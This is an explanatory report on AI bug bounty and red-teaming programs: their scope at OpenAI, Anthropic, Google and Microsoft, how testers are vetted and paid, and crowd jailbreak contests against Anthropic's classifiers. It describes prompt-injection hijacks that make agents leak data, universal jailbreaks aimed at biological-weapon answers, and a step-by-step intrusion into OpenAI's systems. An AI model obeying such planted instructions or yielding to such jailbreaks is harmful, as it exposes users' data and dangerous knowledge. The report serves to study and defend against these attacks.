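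Such a rule would be harder to write for discrimination or political misinformation. One biased answer proves little, because bias usually shows up as a difference between groups over many answers. People also disagree about what counts as misinformation. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least collect these reports through a dedicated channel, track how they change over time, and share data with outside researchers, though they do not argue that companies should pay for all of them. This seems a sensible minimum, since a company needs to know how often harms occur to decide which ones deserve a bounty.

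### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty

When Piao and colleagues collected their data, OpenAI was one of the eight vendors that sent AI reports to an unpaid channel. That changed on 25 March 2026, when OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which Bugcrowd hosts. It accepts reports of problems that could lead to abuse or harm even if they don't count as security vulnerabilities, and it covers three areas.

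The first is AI agents. OpenAI pays for prompt injections that reliably hijack a victim's agent, such as OpenAI's browser or ChatGPT Agent, and make it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. Marta's web page would fall under this heading. OpenAI also pays if one of its agents does something forbidden on OpenAI's own website at scale, which might mean opening thousands of free accounts. Any other harmful action by an agent can qualify if the tester shows that the harm is plausible and material.

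These rules extend to agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Anyone testing these agents must also follow the terms of any other company involved. For example, someone who hides an attack in a shared calendar has to check the calendar provider's rules as well as OpenAI's.

The second area is OpenAI's proprietary information, particularly about how its models reason. Before answering, many recent models work through a problem in text that users don't see in full. A competitor who could extract that text might use it to train a rival model. The third area is account and platform integrity, which covers ways to get around controls on automation, fake the signals that make an account look trustworthy, and evade a ban. A flaw that gives someone access to data or features beyond their permissions belongs in the security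 bounty instead.

Much of what OpenAI calls a safety program protects OpenAI itself. The theft of reasoning text mainly harms the company. Ban evasion can also harm others, since a fraudster who gets back onto ChatGPT can go on to cheat them.

Like a security bounty, the program also requires that a flaw be something an attacker could abuse to cause material harm, according to ITPro. If a user asks an agent to tidy a folder and it deletes her wedding photos, she has been harmed, and the agent has a flaw in the sense used by Longpre and colleagues, which doesn't require an attacker. To qualify for the bounty, though, a tester would probably have to show how someone else could trigger the deletion on purpose.

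OpenAI leaves jailbreaks to its private campaigns, which cover particular kinds of harm, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. However, the announcement doesn't draw a clear boundary. One sentence excludes all jailbreaks, while another excludes "general content-policy bypasses" only if they have no demonstrable impact on safety or abuse, as with rude language. OpenAI also says it may pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

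A tester who finds a jailbreak that produces detailed, hard-to-find instructions for a chemical weapon would struggle to apply these rules. The impact is obvious, but the flaw is a jailbreak, it may have no discrete fix, and the permanent private program concerns biology. OpenAI could solve this by naming the kinds of jailbreak it always wants to hear about and providing an address for reporting them even when no campaign is open.

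### How the other large developers compare

Anthropic pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which OpenAI's public program leaves out. Its safety bounty, run through HackerOne, covers jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that screen conversations for dangerous material. Testers apply to join, receive a set of harmful biological questions, and can earn up to $35,000 for a new method that draws out detailed answers. Ordinary technical bugs go to a separate program.

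Anthropic has narrowed the subjects of its jailbreak bounties while raising the maximum reward. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it offered up to $15,000 in August 2024 for jailbreaks concerning cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for jailbreaks concerning those weapons alone. The current program focuses mainly on biology. This makes sense if Anthropic expects the worst harm from biology, but a tester with a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks now has less reason to report it to this program.

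Google has instead moved away from jailbreaks and towards a list of outcomes it will pay for. In 2024 it acknowledged that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects" and that testers kept asking to be paid for them. It did not commit to paying, but planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and find ways to assess them. Google opened a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that the bounty's rules still exclude jailbreaks, along with prompt injections and alignment issues, because Google does not consider a bounty the right format for problems with content.

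Google's new rules exclude prompt injections as a category, but an attack that uses one can still qualify because the rules now define eligible attacks by the damage they do instead of the technique. Such damage includes changing a victim's data or leaking sensitive information without the user's approval. Marta's hijack would probably qualify as a leak. If her page only made Google's assistant praise the boots, she would have to report it through the feedback button inside the product.

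An advantage of that button over a bounty form is that Google asks for feedback reports to include the model, the context and other technical details, which its reviewers lacked when they tried to repeat failures. But Google doesn't pay for feedback, and a skilled tester is unlikely to spend a week on a problem that earns no bounty.

As of May 2026, Microsoft did not normally pay for reports of prompt injections in its Copilot assistants that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, leaks of the assistants' hidden instructions, or factually incorrect content. It also excluded cases in which the model only appears to run code. For example, a tester might ask Copilot to list the files on its server, receive a convincing list of invented names, and report it as a serious breach.

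| Failure | OpenAI, safety bounty | Anthropic, safety bounty | Google, AI bounty | Microsoft, Copilot bounties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hijacked assistant leaks someone else's data | Pays if the hijack is reliable | Outside this program | Pays | Can pay, since another user suffers |
| Jailbreak in the tester's own session | Private campaigns only | Pays accepted testers for universal jailbreaks, mainly on biology | Unpaid feedback | Normally excluded |
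| False statement | Case by case, if it leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix | Outside this program | Unpaid feedback | Normally excluded |
| Leak of company secrets | Pays, including for hidden reasoning | Outside this program | Pays for model parameters | Normally excludes hidden instructions |

By May 2026 Microsoft had softened its exclusions slightly by adding a note to its AI bounty that a report outside the program's scope might still earn an award under the company's Standard Award Policy. The same page refers flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, which is reasonable because Microsoft can't retrain another company's model. But a tester who jailbreaks an OpenAI model through a Microsoft product may be directed to OpenAI, whose public bounty does not pay for jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports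 themselves or name the model and link to its developer's policy.

Companies also narrow their scope because they receive too many reports. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source software bounty after a surge of mostly invalid automated submissions, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Google asked testers to use its other programs in the meantime and promised an update in early 2027.

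## Who are the testers, and how are they recruited and vetted?

Anyone can open an account on Bugcrowd or HackerOne and report flaws to unpaid disclosure programs. Testers generally have to prove their identity before they can report to a paid program. Companies that run private programs also select their testers, usually based on past reports and sometimes through an application.

### Open sign-up

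Marta must prove her identity before she can report her hijack to a paid program. On Bugcrowd, she takes a live selfie with her webcam and uploads a passport, identity card or driving licence, according to Bugcrowd's *Verifying Your Identity*. HackerOne uses an outside company, Veriff, and testers must renew the check every year. According to HackerOne's *ID Verification*, each person can verify only one profile, and HackerOne makes no exceptions for people whose documents Veriff doesn't support, so a skilled tester could lose access to paid work because of the country that issued her passport.

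HackerOne already checked identities before paying rewards, as Baran of Cyber Security News notes. Its 2026 rule, a response to spam, makes it harder for banned users to return under a new name. But checking identity doesn't test skill, so public bounties still attract many people who aren't ready for them.

OpenAI's security bounty drew a "noisy" first response in 2023, with only one accepted vulnerability for about every 90 sign-ups. The Record reported that Bugcrowd steered less skilled participants towards its training program, Bugcrowd University, hoping they would do better later. The ratio probably overstates the wasted effort, because some people who signed up may never have filed a report.

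*Platform Openness* (Zrahia, Markovich and Kretschmer, 2025) provides a better measure of the burden. The study covers more than 480,000 reports filed on Bugcrowd between 2012 and mid-2021, before the platform sold AI testing, and looks closely at 86 programs that had switched from private to public. Opening a program brought in an average of 23 extra reports a week. Six described new vulnerabilities and seven were duplicates, so reviewers presumably rejected the other ten or so. Much of the increase faded within three or four weeks, although the programs still received more reports than before the switch.

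The customer therefore had to review about 17 useless reports a week to get six useful ones. That is worthwhile if each report takes only a few minutes to check. It is less worthwhile for AI hijacks, because trying each of those 17 attacks ten times would take 170 attempts.

### Invitation

Most programs avoid this cost by staying private. In the Bugcrowd data, private programs made up 92% of those that never switched.

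Bugcrowd uses software to pick testers for these programs, based on whether their past reports match the work, whether they have filed good reports in the past 90 days, and how they have performed overall. A customer's requirements on location or background checks can also affect the choice, according to Bugcrowd's *Viewing and Accepting Invitations*. Bugcrowd has listed minimum criteria on its forum, including a verified identity or background check, at least 75% accuracy, four valid findings, and one original finding rated P3 or higher. The original finding can come from an unpaid program, so newcomers can qualify before they have been paid.

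HackerOne looks for a clean conduct record and at least one valid report, or more than 25 points from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. According to HackerOne's *Invitations* guide for customers, its software then estimates who is most likely to find a vulnerability and sends invitations until the program receives as many valid reports as the customer wants. HackerOne suggests starting with a target of five reports every 30 days. A program with a low target may therefore invite only a small share of the testers.

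Invited testers can read a brief that the public can't see, and they usually face fewer competitors. In return, they must not talk about the program, which HackerOne's *Invitations* guide for testers calls the "one universal rule". Testers with the best records can qualify for HackerOne's Clear status, which requires a criminal background check and at least $15,000 in lifetime earnings, among other things. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has an invitation-only tier that gives consistently good testers higher rewards, faster responses and closer contact with its engineers (GitHub, 2026).

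Choosing testers by their record brings in better ones, at least for ordinary bugs. Zrahia and colleagues found that testers had discovered an average of 97 unique vulnerabilities by the time they first reported to a private program, compared with 11 for a public one. The odds that a report described a new vulnerability were also 1.8 times higher in private programs.

However, a tester's record only shows that they are good at finding what earlier programs accepted. A nurse who can spot dangerous advice from a medical chatbot has no accuracy score, so the software would probably pass her over. The customer could invite her by name, but HackerOne advises customers not to invite people they don't know.

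Newcomers may also find it harder to build a record. In February 2026, the Node.js project, which maintains a widely used tool for running JavaScript, stopped accepting HackerOne reports from people without a track record. Its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) tells them to contact its security team on Slack, a messaging service, instead.

### Applying to test dangerous subjects

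Applications let a developer consider experience that doesn't appear in a platform's records. OpenAI asks applicants to its private biology program for their name, affiliation and experience, and they must already have a ChatGPT account. The invitation doesn't mention a minimum qualification or a criminal background check.

Anthropic was more specific about whom it wanted. In 2024 it sought experienced AI security researchers and people who had shown that they could jailbreak language models, according to *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*. It invited successful applicants to test unreleased safeguards. For a later round, it brought back earlier participants and let others apply on similar grounds, according to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. A biologist who had never attacked a model might not have qualified for either round.

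Developers have good reasons to choose testers when the subject is dangerous. Marta can test her hijack fairly safely because the only victim is an account she owns. A tester who succeeds in a biology program has a working method for getting dangerous answers, and possibly the answers themselves. Even the list of questions could be useful to someone planning an attack. Testers' attempts also look much like real misuse, so the developer needs to know which accounts belong to them. The non-disclosure agreement OpenAI requires helps with honest participants but won't stop someone who joined to cause harm.

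Anthropic said it started with invitations for a more practical reason, to refine its processes and give testers timely feedback before expanding the program.

A developer that selects its testers may turn away the person who would have broken the safeguard. Asking applicants for an affiliation could favour people at universities and security firms over talented amateurs, even if the developer doesn't intend it.

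### Who takes part

Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026) draws on more than 2,000 survey responses from the platform's users. Of the respondents, 94% were male, 54% were aged 18 to 24, and 92% were 34 or younger. About 69% had graduated from college. Two-thirds tested part-time, and 81% of those worked in a security-related field. The most common countries were India, Bangladesh and Egypt, followed by the United States.

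About 3% of respondents were under 18. HackerOne also accepts children over 13, who must collect their rewards through a parent or guardian, according to IT Brew. HackerOne's standard identity check is only for adults, so minors have to ask its support staff about alternatives.

Dave Gerry, Bugcrowd's chief executive, told IT Brew that under-18s were one of the platform's fastest-growing groups. He also said the company had recruited in gamers' chatrooms and on Reddit, and that young testers were better at newer attacks such as prompt injection. The article gives no figures for the last claim, and Gerry has an interest in promoting his company's testers.

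Many testers use AI, but fewer may know how to test it. In Bugcrowd's survey, 82% of respondents used AI in their work. 64% named network and infrastructure security among their strongest skills, and 62% named software and application security. AI was not among the five strongest skills that Bugcrowd listed, although 51% of respondents considered it one of the most valuable.

HackerOne's surveys suggest wide interest in AI testing. In 2025, 41% of respondents said they already tested AI products, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025). A year later, 85% said they were actively building their AI skills, according to Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO*. The two figures can't be used to measure growth in AI testing, because the questions were different and people who are building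 AI skills may not have tested any AI products. HackerOne (2026) also cautions that each year's survey uses an independent sample.

Both platforms' surveys have a self-selection problem. People who rarely use a platform, or who gave up after several rejected reports, are less likely to answer its questionnaire. Bugcrowd gives no response rate and doesn't explain how it chose its respondents. HackerOne surveyed 408 active testers in summer 2026, and the year before it had put its community at more than two million.

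The surveys may also miss the people who file a large share of the reports. Zrahia and colleagues found that the top 100 users had filed nearly 23% of all reports on Bugcrowd. Readers can learn little about such a small group from a survey that counts every response equally.

### What are they suited to test?

These testers are well suited to hijacks like Marta's, which require building a web page, capturing data on a server and explaining how the parts work together. They should also be good at finding leaks between accounts and making an agent exceed its permissions. Most of them already do similar security work.

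Biology is harder because a tester can get past a safeguard without knowing whether the model's answer is correct. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this problem by setting the questions themselves. The tester only has to get the model to answer, and someone with the right knowledge can then judge the result. But testers then search only for dangers the developer has already thought of, and a person with laboratory experience might think of others.

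Testers may also lack the medical knowledge needed to assess health chatbots. Bugcrowd's list of its users' ten most common occupations includes education, engineering and marketing, but not healthcare or science. A typical security tester might find that a health chatbot leaks patients' records, but not notice that it has recommended two drugs that are dangerous together.

*Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of people who test generative AI, quotes a practitioner who argues that experts from different fields need to contribute the problems that red teams test. Developers can combine this domain expertise with expertise in red teaming. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which sorts past exercises by who took part, lists one by Gehrmann and colleagues under both expert red-teamers and domain experts.

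Platforms can also recruit this way. HackerOne says it selects testers for its AI red-teaming projects partly by their knowledge of the subject, and that it can meet a customer's demographic or geographical requirements. But this works only if the customer knows what to ask for. A bank that asks for "AI experts" to test its loan adviser may get people who are very good at prompt injection but know nothing about lending.

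The crowd's languages could be an advantage in testing AI. At least 79% of Bugcrowd's respondents speak two or more languages, while *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most testing of AI is still limited to English. A tester in Dhaka could check whether a safeguard that works in English also works in Bengali. However, neither Bugcrowd nor HackerOne mentions language in the invitation criteria described above, so a customer that needs Bengali speakers should ask for them.

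A tester may also know the language but have no experience of the harm. A man who speaks perfect Bengali may miss a veiled threat that a Bangladeshi woman would notice immediately. Women made up only 5% of Bugcrowd's respondents, so a customer that wants to test for this kind of abuse probably needs to recruit some testers elsewhere.

Some evidence suggests that a tester's background matters. *STAR* (2024) cites several studies in which race, gender and region influenced people's judgments of objectionable content, and warns that a majority vote can hide the judgments of minorities. These studies concern what people consider harmful, not whether testers from different backgrounds find different flaws.

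*STAR* also reports that most members of earlier red teams identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that men often outnumbered women. Bugcrowd's testers come from a much wider range of countries, but their gender imbalance is at least as bad.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 50 of them produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much more effective than others. The researchers could not tell whether demographic background was related to these differences because they had collected the attacks anonymously.

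*Reality Check* (2025) argues that members of the public can reveal cultural and linguistic failures that expert testers don't anticipate. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. There is stronger evidence that people's backgrounds affect how they judge an answer, so the choice of reviewers matters as much as the choice of testers. A customer worried about Bengali-language abuse of women should have Bengali-speaking women review the reports as well as write the attacks, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise the threat will reject a valid report.

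## How are testers paid, and what does the pay encourage?

Testers earn money through platforms in three main ways. A bounty pays for each valid report, a challenge offers a prize for a set task, and a penetration test pays a fee for the work itself. Testers who find nothing go unpaid in a bounty or a challenge, but the customer still pays them for a penetration test.

### Rewards, prizes and fees

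If Marta spends two weeks on the assistant and finds nothing, or finds a hijack that someone else reported the day before, a bounty pays her nothing. This encourages testers to look for flaws that are quick to find and easy to prove, and to report them at once. It gives them no reason to tell the customer which parts of the product they tested without finding flaws, so a customer that receives no reports can't tell whether its product is secure or untested.

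Competing for a set-challenge prize is usually riskier for testers. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its biology questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it using several prompts. A team with nine answers wasn't entitled to anything, although OpenAI said it might make smaller awards for partial wins. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled the main reward to $50,000 for its newer models and kept the partial awards discretionary.

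This kind of prize suits a developer that wants to know whether its safeguards can fail completely, but it can also delay useful information. Suppose a team has a prompt that gets nine answers. If the team reports it, OpenAI may pay a small award or nothing, and may block the prompt before the team finds the tenth answer. The team is better off keeping quiet, even though OpenAI would want to know about the nine answers immediately. Publishing a set award for partial results would help, especially if teams that reported them could still win the main prize.

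In a hypothetical penetration test, a customer pays three testers $4,000 each for 40 hours, or $100 an hour, whatever they find. Because the pay is fixed, the customer can ask for work that nobody would do for a bounty, such as checking sixty permission settings and recording that 58 are correct. However, a tester who finds a serious flaw on the first morning earns no more for finding another on the last afternoon, so the customer has to rely on the testers' professionalism and their hope of being hired again.

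HackerOne's AI red teaming is a fixed project too, but it pays per finding, so its testers still bear the risk of finding nothing.

### How OpenAI's rewards have changed

OpenAI advertised rewards of $200 to $20,000 when it launched its security bounty in April 2023. Pringle (2023), in *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'*, reported that testers had found 14 flaws within a day. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, and one was $6,500.

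In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum bug bounty reward to $100,000 for exceptional findings. It also introduced temporary bonuses for particular kinds of flaw, the first of which ran until 30 April, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025) reports that this first bonus doubled the rewards for certain access-control flaws, which let people see or do things without permission, to between $400 and $13,000.

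Those figures suggest that ordinary rewards had not risen with the maximum. Half of $400 to $13,000 is $200 to $6,500, the range OpenAI listed on Bugcrowd when its maximum was still $20,000. In November 2026, OpenAI again gave $6,500 as the old reward for a flaw that let an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. The top ordinary reward had probably stayed the same for more than three years, while the advertised maximum had risen fivefold.

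The November 2026 increase raised ordinary rewards too. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, as Help Net Security reported. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, while the limit for exceptional flaws remains $100,000. Bonuses then multiply the base reward, and OpenAI's largest example comes to $171,925:

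$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × loyalty factor = $171,925

According to Punto Informatico, the factor of 1.30 is for a flaw in a recent feature and the factor of 1.15 is for a high-quality report. The example also assumes that the tester has reached the top level of OpenAI's five-tier loyalty program. The first two bonuses bring the reward to $149,500, and $171,925 is exactly 1.15 times that, so the loyalty factor also appears to be 1.15.

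This is an inference from the total, but OpenAI's other example supports it. Under the new rules, the one-click account takeover would earn $51,577, and the same three factors give that figure, to within a dollar, if the base reward is $30,000.

| Step | Exceptional flaw | Critical flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Recent feature (× 1.30) | $130,000 | $39,000 |
| High-quality report (× 1.15) | $149,500 | $44,850 |
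| Top loyalty level (× 1.15, inferred) | $171,925 | $51,577.50 |

Clubic notes that these amounts are illustrative. Few testers will qualify for every bonus, so the new maximum probably matters less to most of them than the increase in the base reward for critical flaws, from $6,500 to as much as $30,000.

The quality bonus pays testers for work that OpenAI's engineers would otherwise have to do. A reliable demonstration isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it. For a hijack, a tester might run the attack fifty times instead of ten. On a $2,500 reward, the bonus would be $375, which should cover the extra attempts.

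The bonus for recent features draws testers to code that few people have examined. Testers already have a reason to look at new code, because they face less competition for each flaw. Adding a bonus could leave older features neglected, even though a leak of private chats is just as harmful in a three-year-old feature as in a new one.

Because of the loyalty bonus, OpenAI may pay two people different amounts for the same flaw. The bonus could still be worth its cost if it keeps skilled testers who already know OpenAI's products from moving to another company's program. But it does nothing to attract newcomers, who might notice flaws the regulars have missed.

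These increases apply to the security bounty. OpenAI's safety bounty started with a maximum of $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, Briefly's summary of SecurityWeek's coverage. If that limit still applies, the base reward for a critical security flaw can be four times the maximum for a safety flaw. Marta would therefore have good reason to describe her hijack as a data leak instead of agent misbehaviour, although OpenAI can move her report to the other program.

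### What is a search worth?

A tester can estimate whether a search is worth the time by working out its expected return, which is the average result over many similar searches:

expected return = (chance of a valid finding × chance of being first × reward) − cost of time

Suppose Marta plans to spend 40 hours searching an established feature of the assistant for flaws. She thinks she has a 30% chance of finding a valid one, and a 60% chance of being the first to report it if she does. The reward is $2,500, and she could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. Her expected reward is 0.30 × 0.60 × $2,500, or $450, and her time is worth $800, so she should expect to lose $350. The table compares this search with some alternatives. All the numbers are invented.

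| Search | Chance of a valid finding | Chance of being first | Reward | Cost of 40 hours | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established feature | 30% | 60% | $2,500 | $800 | −$350 |
| Same feature, tester values time at $5 an hour | 30% | 60% | $2,500 | $200 | +$250 |
| New feature | 50% | 80% | $2,500 | $800 | +$200 |
| New feature with a 1.30 bonus | 50% | 80% | $3,250 | $800 | +$500 |
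| Established feature, double reward, more competitors | 30% | 30% | $5,000 | $800 | −$350 |

A search for vulnerabilities that pays too little for a tester who could earn $20 an hour elsewhere can still be worthwhile for one who could earn $5. This may help explain why India, Bangladesh and Egypt are the most common countries among Bugcrowd's survey respondents, although the survey doesn't show that pay is the reason.

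A higher reward can also attract competitors until the average tester is no better off. In the last row of the table, the reward doubles but the chance of being first halves, so Marta still expects to lose $350. The customer benefits because more people are searching. It pays twice as much for the flaw but nothing for the other testers' time, although somebody has to review their duplicate reports.

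Income is also more irregular than an average suggests. Marta has an 18% chance of a reward from each search of the established feature. If she makes ten searches, for a total of 400 hours, she has about a 14% chance of earning nothing. A part-time tester with a salary can tolerate that risk much more easily than someone who relies on bounties to pay rent.

Testers spent about 3,000 hours on Anthropic's first jailbreak trial, which had a top prize of $15,000. One such prize spread over all those hours comes to $5 an hour. Nobody was paid at that rate, because only testers who succeed win a prize, but the figure shows how much effort a developer can attract with a fairly small sum.

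Testers have to work quickly to earn well from ordinary bounties. Walshe and Simpson's figures for HackerOne programs in 2018 and 2019 work out to about $540 per valid report. Even if the tester received all of that, they could spend only 27 hours on each paid report, including failed searches, to earn $20 an hour.

Testers may accept a poor expected return because they want to learn a new skill or build the record that brings private invitations. These benefits are worth much more to a student starting a career than to an experienced chemist asked to spend a weekend testing a chatbot.

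### Do higher rewards bring more reports?

Earlier studies cited by Piao and colleagues found that bounties increase the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than internal security spending. A company can use these findings to help decide whether to offer a bounty, but not to estimate how many more reports it would get by raising its bounty from $6,500 to $30,000.

By its own count, OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, according to eWeek, and 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is roughly nine a month in the program's first two years and nearly 17 a month in the year after the maximum reward rose to $100,000.

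The higher maximum probably explains only part of this increase, if any. OpenAI was also releasing new products, which gave testers more to attack, and better AI tools made bugs easier to find. The higher maximum applied only to exceptional findings, which most testers could not expect to make. The temporary bonus may have helped, but it ended after about a month.

The November 2026 changes will provide a better test because they affect ordinary findings too. OpenAI could publish the monthly number of new, valid reports at each severity level before and after the changes. It should also count duplicates and invalid reports, since higher rewards make doubtful reports more tempting to send. A tester who thinks a claim has a 2% chance of earning $30,000 may well spend ten minutes filing it, even if a reviewer then needs an hour to reject it.

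### Serious flaws and small rewards

In July 2026, a security start-up called Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's internal code through the company's community forum. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools, gaining access to employee accounts* describes how the attack worked:

1. Hacktron uploaded a malicious image as a profile picture. The forum's software, which another company makes, used an outdated component to process the image, and this let Hacktron run its own code on the server.
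2. Hacktron then exploited a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, the system that lets one login open several services, to get into employees' ChatGPT and Codex accounts.
3. One employee's account was connected to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps private code. Hacktron used the connection to propose a harmless change to that code as proof of access.

Hacktron says it then stopped without studying or downloading the code. OpenAI fixed the problem within 14 hours of the report and paid $6,500.

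The $6,500 payment was the top of OpenAI's ordinary range, but only 6.5% of the $100,000 it offered for an exceptional finding. OpenAI may have paid less because the attack began in another company's software. But few flaws could do more damage to a software company than one that lets outsiders into its private code, so this one seems to have deserved the larger reward.

Under the new rules, the same report might earn $30,000 as a critical flaw or up to $100,000 as an exceptional one, before bonuses. Hacktron won't receive the difference, because OpenAI is topping up only rewards from the 30 days before its 2 November announcement, and Hacktron had been paid by 18 September.

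Publicity may have made up for some of the shortfall. A security start-up can show customers that it broke into OpenAI, and that could easily be worth more than $6,500. An individual who tests part-time has less use for the attention and depends more on the reward.

The case also shows a conflict between how bounties pay and how they restrict testing. If Hacktron had stopped at the forum, it could have reported only a flaw in a discussion site. It proved that the flaw was far more serious by going on into employees' accounts. But OpenAI's rules require testers to use only their own accounts unless they have permission, and to stop if a flaw exposes other people's data. A tester who follows these rules and stops early may earn less. OpenAI could fix this by having its own engineers work out how far an attack could have gone, and basing the bounty on their assessment.

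Other testers have received even less for flaws that sound serious. OpenAI paid Parameter Labs $5,000 for finding a way to read private chats, according to Punto Informatico, which considers OpenAI's old rewards low compared with its competitors'. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a report that ChatGPT had exposed other users' personal and health information. The report received P1, Bugcrowd's highest priority, and $2,000, so the highest priority doesn't guarantee a top reward. This is Uzonyi's own account, and he acknowledges the problem of telling a real leak from a hallucination, but OpenAI did accept the report.

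For comparison, Intigriti's July newsletter (2026) features a $15,000 reward for hacking Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for businesses. A few publicised cases can't show which company generally pays more, since testers are more likely to talk about unusually large or insultingly small rewards.

### Should AI flaws have their own prices?

Piao and colleagues suggest that the four vendors that pay less for AI flaws than for ordinary bugs may believe that AI flaws do less damage or are easier to find.

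Paying less for flaws that are easy to find can make sense. Suppose a tester needs an average of five hours to find a prompt injection and 20 hours to find an ordinary bug that does the same damage. Rewards of $500 and $2,000 would both pay $100 an hour, so the lower reward could still attract testers. But the customer would have to raise the reward for prompt injections once testers had found the easy ones. Otherwise testers would move on, and the customer could mistake their departure for an improvement in its security.

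A severity rating should already account for damage, so the belief that AI flaws do less damage is a poor reason for a separate price list. If a hijacked assistant and a broken permission check leak the same emails, the victims are equally badly off. A company that pays less for the hijack encourages testers to look for broken permission checks instead.

The nine vendors that pay more for AI flaws often class their AI products as core assets, according to the study. Higher rewards can also help recruit testers who have mostly worked on websites and networks, since they must learn to attack language models before they can earn anything from that work. This reason for paying more will weaken as more of these testers learn how.

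Companies are still adjusting these prices. Piao and colleagues found 205 changes to AI-related parts of vendors' policies between 2018 and August 2025, 36 of which concerned rewards. Microsoft made the most changes, mainly to its prices and the criteria for setting them. A tester who spends months learning to find one kind of flaw therefore risks having the reward for it cut before the effort pays off.

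### Who profits from a report after the reward?

A bounty pays for a report once, but the method in it may remain useful for years. In January 2026, HackerOne launched Agentic PTaaS, a penetration-testing service that combines AI agents with human experts. HackerOne said the agents were trained and refined on proprietary knowledge about exploits, built up over years of testing companies' systems. In February, the Russian security magazine Хакер reported that testers wanted to know whether this included their reports. One former HackerOne tester said publicly that he hoped the company had not used his.

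HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, denied that the company trains generative AI models on testers' reports or customers' confidential data, either itself or through outside suppliers. She said it also doesn't use the reports to fine-tune or otherwise improve models, and that it prohibits its suppliers from keeping the data or using it to train their own models. The company announced it would update its terms.

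Her denial covers the use that worried testers most, but it doesn't explain where the agents' knowledge of exploits came from. An agent can also use a report without being trained on it, for example by looking up an old attack and trying it on a new customer's website. It's unclear from Хакер's account whether HackerOne's agents do this, and the new terms should specify whether they do.

Competitors took the opportunity to reassure their own testers. Intigriti's chief executive, Stijn Jans, told the company's testers that their work belonged to them. Bugcrowd's terms already prohibited third parties from training AI models on testers' or customers' data, although that ban doesn't by itself restrict Bugcrowd.

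Testers have a financial reason to care whether agents learn from their reports. If an agent learns from Marta's report how to hide instructions in web pages, it can try the same method on hundreds of other assistants before she gets to them. She would earn one reward but be much less likely to be first with her next report. If she suspects this will happen, she may send only enough to prove that the flaw exists, leaving out her failed attempts and the reasoning that led her to it. OpenAI's 15% quality bonus pays testers to explain more, but on a $2,500 reward it comes to $375, a low price for a method that Marta expects to use again.

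## What happened when crowds were paid to defeat a model's safeguards?

Testers found no universal jailbreak in Anthropic's first contest, one in a public demonstration in February 2025, and five more in later tests. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest safeguards had held so far. OpenAI has run similar contests since July 2025 but appears not to have published any of their outcomes.

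### Why a fixed list and a single method?

Both companies give testers a list of five to ten forbidden questions and pay the main prize for one method that gets answers to all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic wants this by describing what an untrained person would need from a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. The person would have many separate questions and would need answers to nearly all of them. The answers would have to be detailed, because general knowledge wouldn't be enough, and reliable, because a novice can't tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

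The researchers illustrate this with a simple model of a weapons project as a series of steps. Based on the best tester in their first trial, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. An attacker who needs a detailed answer at every step would complete ten steps only 0.6% of the time and twenty steps about 0.004% of the time. The researchers also assume that the steps are independent and equally hard, and an attacker who can retry failed questions would do much better. But the model shows why a method that works on every question is far more dangerous than one that works on most of them.

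A fixed list of questions also makes grading possible. Anthropic had a model without safeguards answer each question, turned those answers into a checklist, and used a language model to check testers' answers against it. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards. The list keeps testers from choosing only easy questions. In the first trial, more than 30 reports included an answer to the easiest question, and only four included an answer to the hardest.

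### Anthropic's first trial

Anthropic received 800 applications for its first trial, which ran for two months on HackerOne, and invited 405 people. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the safeguards blocked them at least three times. Participants tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons while the first Constitutional Classifiers screened their prompts and the model's responses.

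The usual figure of "more than 3,000 hours" is cautious. The researchers' best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based this estimate on usage logs and adjusted it using testers' self-reported hours, so it could be too high.

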